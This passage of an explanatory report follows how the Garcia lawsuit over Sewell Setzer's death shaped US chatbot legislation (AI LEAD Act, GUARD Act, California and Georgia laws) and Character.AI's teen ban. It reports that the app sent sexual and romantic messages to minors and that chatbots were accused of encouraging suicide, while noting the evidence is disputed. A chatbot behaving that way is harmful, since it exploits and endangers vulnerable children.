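The bankruptcy also makes it less likely that any court will rule on similar claims against the company, because a Chapter 11 filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the filer. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies also wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Such a sale would generally leave families to seek money from the sale proceeds instead of from the new owner. States can usually continue suits that enforce their own consumer-protection laws, so a case like Kentucky's is more likely to reach a judgment, though the court would not have to decide what happened to Setzer.

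## How did the claim change laws and the company's product?

Garcia was campaigning for new laws well before her suit ended. Garcia closed her written testimony of September 2025 with six requests to Congress:

- Protect state laws on product liability and consumer protection, so that families can hold AI companies responsible.
- Ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot output to children.
- Require age assurance (methods for checking or estimating whether a user is an adult), safety testing and crisis protocols.
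- Stop companies from using trade secrets to keep parents from seeing their own children's data.
- Make clear that the First Amendment is no defense for child exploitation through AI products.
- Keep investigating the industry.

The first request was partly defensive. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, but Courthouse News' *Georgia lawmakers grapple with AI threats to children* (2025) reported that lobbyists were still pushing for federal rules that would override state ones. Congress cannot fully grant the request about the First Amendment, because courts decide what the Constitution protects. None of the six requests depends on whether "grooming" is the right word for what happened to Garcia's son.

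### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, 13 days after Garcia testified. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when one harms them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, developers could be liable for defective design or a missing warning, and could not rely on contract terms that waive a user's right to sue.

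The bill would establish that an AI system is a product. This would have helped Garcia with one of her main legal problems, since Judge Conway had accepted only part of her argument that Character.AI was a product. A company could still argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. The bill would make suits easier to bring, but it has no specific rules on sexual content, suicide, disclosure or minors' access.

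In the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary of the AI LEAD Act, the sponsors wrote that chatbots "have contributed to the deaths of multiple teenagers". That treats the hardest part of Garcia's claim as settled. The committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* quotes a better argument from Hawley, that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and AI should be no different. His argument doesn't assume that a chatbot caused a particular death, since a family would still have to prove it.

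The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, as long as the family sued afterwards. The National Law Review warned that this raises concerns about due process and fairness, because companies could owe damages under rules that did not exist when they designed their products. The sponsors did not address this objection in their launch statements. Two of the groups that endorsed the bill, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, had lawyers working on Garcia's case, so they know the obstacles to such lawsuits well but also have an interest in making them easier.

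BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, lists no action on the bill since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, led a second bill, the GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced on 28 October 2025. It is much closer to Garcia's accusation. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) lists "grooming" among the risks that companion chatbots pose to children, though only in its introductory findings. The Judiciary Committee rewrote the bill in spring 2026, and the new version has four main parts:

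- Companies must keep under-18s off companion chatbots. These include chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship while presenting themselves as a fictional character, a description that fits the Daenerys Character easily.
- Companies must verify that companion users are adults, and asking for a birth date is not enough. They must freeze existing accounts until the users prove their age.
- Every chatbot must disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and none may pose as a licensed professional.
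- Companies face fines of up to $250,000 per offense if they offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or describes such conduct to them erotically. The same fine applies to chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide.

The criminal part avoids the problem of finding intent in software, because prosecutors would have to show only that the company was at least reckless about what its chatbot did, not that anyone wanted to abuse a child. Garcia's lawyers came to make a similar argument about Noam Shazeer. Federal law defines "sexually explicit conduct" fairly narrowly, so the offense would not cover many of the romantic messages Setzer received, but the ban on companions for minors would.

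The bill leaves out several things Garcia asked for. It gives parents no access to their children's data and requires no safety testing or crisis protocol. It also gives families no right of their own to sue. The US attorney general could seek penalties, and state attorneys general could seek court orders. The bill protects state laws that are at least as strict.

The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors* reported that civil liberties groups and privacy advocates called the bill's language overly broad. This was a strong objection to the October version, which required age checks for nearly every chatbot, including ordinary assistants. The rewrite limits the checks to companion chatbots. IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* quotes Hawley calling the bill "common sense, targeted" at the committee meeting, a description that fits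 the rewrite better than the original.

But the definition of a companion is still loose. It can include a chatbot that simulates "emotional interaction" and has exchanges "involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general-purpose assistant might meet that definition whenever it replies warmly to a teenager who tells it about a bad day.

Adults would also lose the ability to use a companion anonymously. The rewritten bill reduces the privacy risk by limiting what companies can collect and forbidding them to share it. It also lets companies rely on age information from a bank or app store, so users would not always have to upload identification. Some adults would probably still stay away because they would not want their identity linked to their intimate conversations. Blumenthal answered critics by saying he was "done with 'trust us'", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's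 *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. That is a reasonable reply to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address adults' worries about privacy.

### Setzer's case in the Senate

The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 on 30 April 2026. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group campaigning for the bill, said that more than 400 parents had written in support and that Garcia attended the vote with other parents. Hawley brought up Setzer's death at the meeting, K-12 Dive reported. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that he presented the bill as the Senate's response to AI companions grooming children and driving them to suicide.

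The accusation had become stronger. In *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), Hawley's office described the audience as parents of children who had died or harmed themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots". The published messages to Setzer are too ambiguous to support that wording. After the settlement, no trial would test Garcia's account.

A ban on sexual messages to children can be justified without a verdict about Setzer, because testers had shown that the app sent such messages to accounts registered to minors. Keeping every 17-year-old off companion chatbots is a bigger step because it rests on the assumption that the relationships themselves are dangerous. One disputed case is weak support for that assumption, however terrible the outcome.

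The GUARD Act has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May 2026 and does not seem to have had a floor vote. It will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. In November Hawley and Durbin were focusing on other bills. One of these would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that it was in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill. Durbin, who retires in January, urged Congress to pass the defense bill before then.

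Congress is also considering rival chatbot bills. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the KIDS Act, which has passed the House, and Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which has passed a Senate committee. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects to Cruz's bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026).

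### State laws

Garcia had more success in the states. The law most clearly connected to her is California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. According to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, an announcement from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, she held a press conference with him and testified for the bill at several hearings. His office also told Setzer's story in the announcement, including Garcia's claim that the company had used "inappropriate subject matter to lure in her son".

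SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must prevent them from exposing minors to sexual content, remind minors that they are talking to an AI, and have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also report each year on the connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts. Families can sue operators that break the law.

California's companion chatbot law requires a procedure that includes referring users to crisis services. This is less than Garcia described when she said the state had "ensured" that the chatbots could not talk to children about suicide. A chatbot could still fail to recognize what a user meant. If Setzer's last messages did not explicitly mention suicide, for example, a system that looks for certain words might have missed them.

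Garcia also testified to a Georgia Senate committee, where Senator Ed Setzler called her case "an earthquake for this country" and urged her not to settle. The Courthouse News article about it is dated April 2025, which must be wrong because it mentions events from May and July. She probably testified on 8 October 2025, because the Georgia Senate's *Senate Impact of Social Media and Artificial Intelligence on Children* (2025) lists a committee hearing on chatbots for that day. The article also reports that a judge had ruled that the First Amendment does not protect chatbots. Conway had only declined to decide that it does, so lawmakers following the coverage could easily have thought the question was settled.

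Jason Anavitarte, who co-wrote the resolution creating the committee, then sponsored SB 540. The governor signed it in May 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. The law bans AI systems from having sexually explicit exchanges or simulating romantic relationships with minors, which is very close to Garcia's "romantic or sensual" request. The Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026) cites mothers' September 2025 testimony to the US Senate but does not name Garcia.

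California's next bill, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the California teenager whose father testified alongside Garcia in the Senate. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes it as building on SB 243. The bill makes operators liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play with children, or against emotional manipulation that isolates children from family and friends. It also requires risk assessments, independent audits and, in some emergencies, notice to parents. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a package of child-safety bills that limits chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. Adam's Law includes time limits, so it was very probably in the package.

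| Measure | Sexual content | Suicide | Disclosure of AI | Minors' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | Fines for sexually explicit content | Fines for soliciting or inducing it | At the start of each conversation | Ban on companions |
| California SB 243 | Operators must prevent exposure | Crisis protocol and annual reports | Notices and reminders for minors | Warning that companions may be unsuitable |
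| California SB 1119 | Liability for sexual and romantic output | Crisis referrals and notice to parents | Already required by SB 243 | Age assurance and time limits |
| Georgia SB 540 | Ban on sexual and simulated romantic exchanges | Crisis resources | Required | Parental controls |

The influence of Setzer's case is harder to trace elsewhere. The Alligator reported that his death became part of the push for a 2026 "AI Bill of Rights" in Florida, his home state, but Gluck and Fryc list no Florida measure among the enacted chatbot laws. The sponsor of Colorado's law said chatbots had encouraged suicide attempts and "engaged in romantic interactions with minors", according to the Colorado House Democrats' *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill* (2026). That resembles Garcia's account, but a Colorado family had also lost a daughter who used chatbots, so the sponsor may not have been referring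 to Setzer.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warned of conflicting rules and "moral panic". Ambrose, who works at a technology-policy think tank, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms to age verification and blanket bans. Georgia's parental controls fit that advice fairly well. But companies also have commercial reasons to want narrow laws. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to get some of their key products exempted.

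### What Character.AI changed

Character Technologies announced its first major restrictions in October 2024, the day Garcia sued. The company aimed to block minors from sexual conversations with Characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The timing suggests that the suit affected the announcement, though the company could hardly have developed the changes in a day.

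Character.AI announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers in December 2024, soon after two Texas families sued the company. In March 2025 it added a weekly email telling parents how much time their children spent on the app and with which Characters. The email did not include the conversations, so it gave parents much less access to data than Garcia later requested.

ParentsTogether Action's tests in September 2025, almost a year after the first restrictions, showed that these measures had not solved the problem. The tests can't show whether the app had improved, because nobody had run the same ones in 2023.

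The company announced its largest change on 29 October 2025, the day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act. It would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until then, it would limit teenagers' chats to two hours a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. After that, they could still make videos and stories with Characters. To find minors who had lied about their age, the company planned to combine its own age-estimating model with outside verification tools, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

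Chief executive Karandeep Anand denied that the ban was a response to specific safety concerns. He called it the right thing to do while the long-term effects on teenagers were unknown. With lawsuits pending, he had a reason not to say the old product had been unsafe. By then the company faced suits from several families, pressure from regulators and a bill that would have required the ban, so Garcia's suit was probably one cause among several.

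Some experts worried about the ban. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had supported SB 243, feared that losing the chatbots suddenly might put some teenagers at risk of self-harm. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that she asked the state to issue a public warning. Her concern was reasonable, since Setzer died five days after his parents took away his phone. The company said it was phasing the ban in and giving users lists of mental health resources.

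Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says the ban has been in force since 25 November 2025, but there seem to be no published tests of how well it works. It will be hardest to enforce against teenagers as determined as Setzer was to get around restrictions. The ban is also a company policy, so the buyer in the bankruptcy sale could try to relax it. The new owner would still have to follow California's SB 243, but that law does not require it to keep teenagers out.
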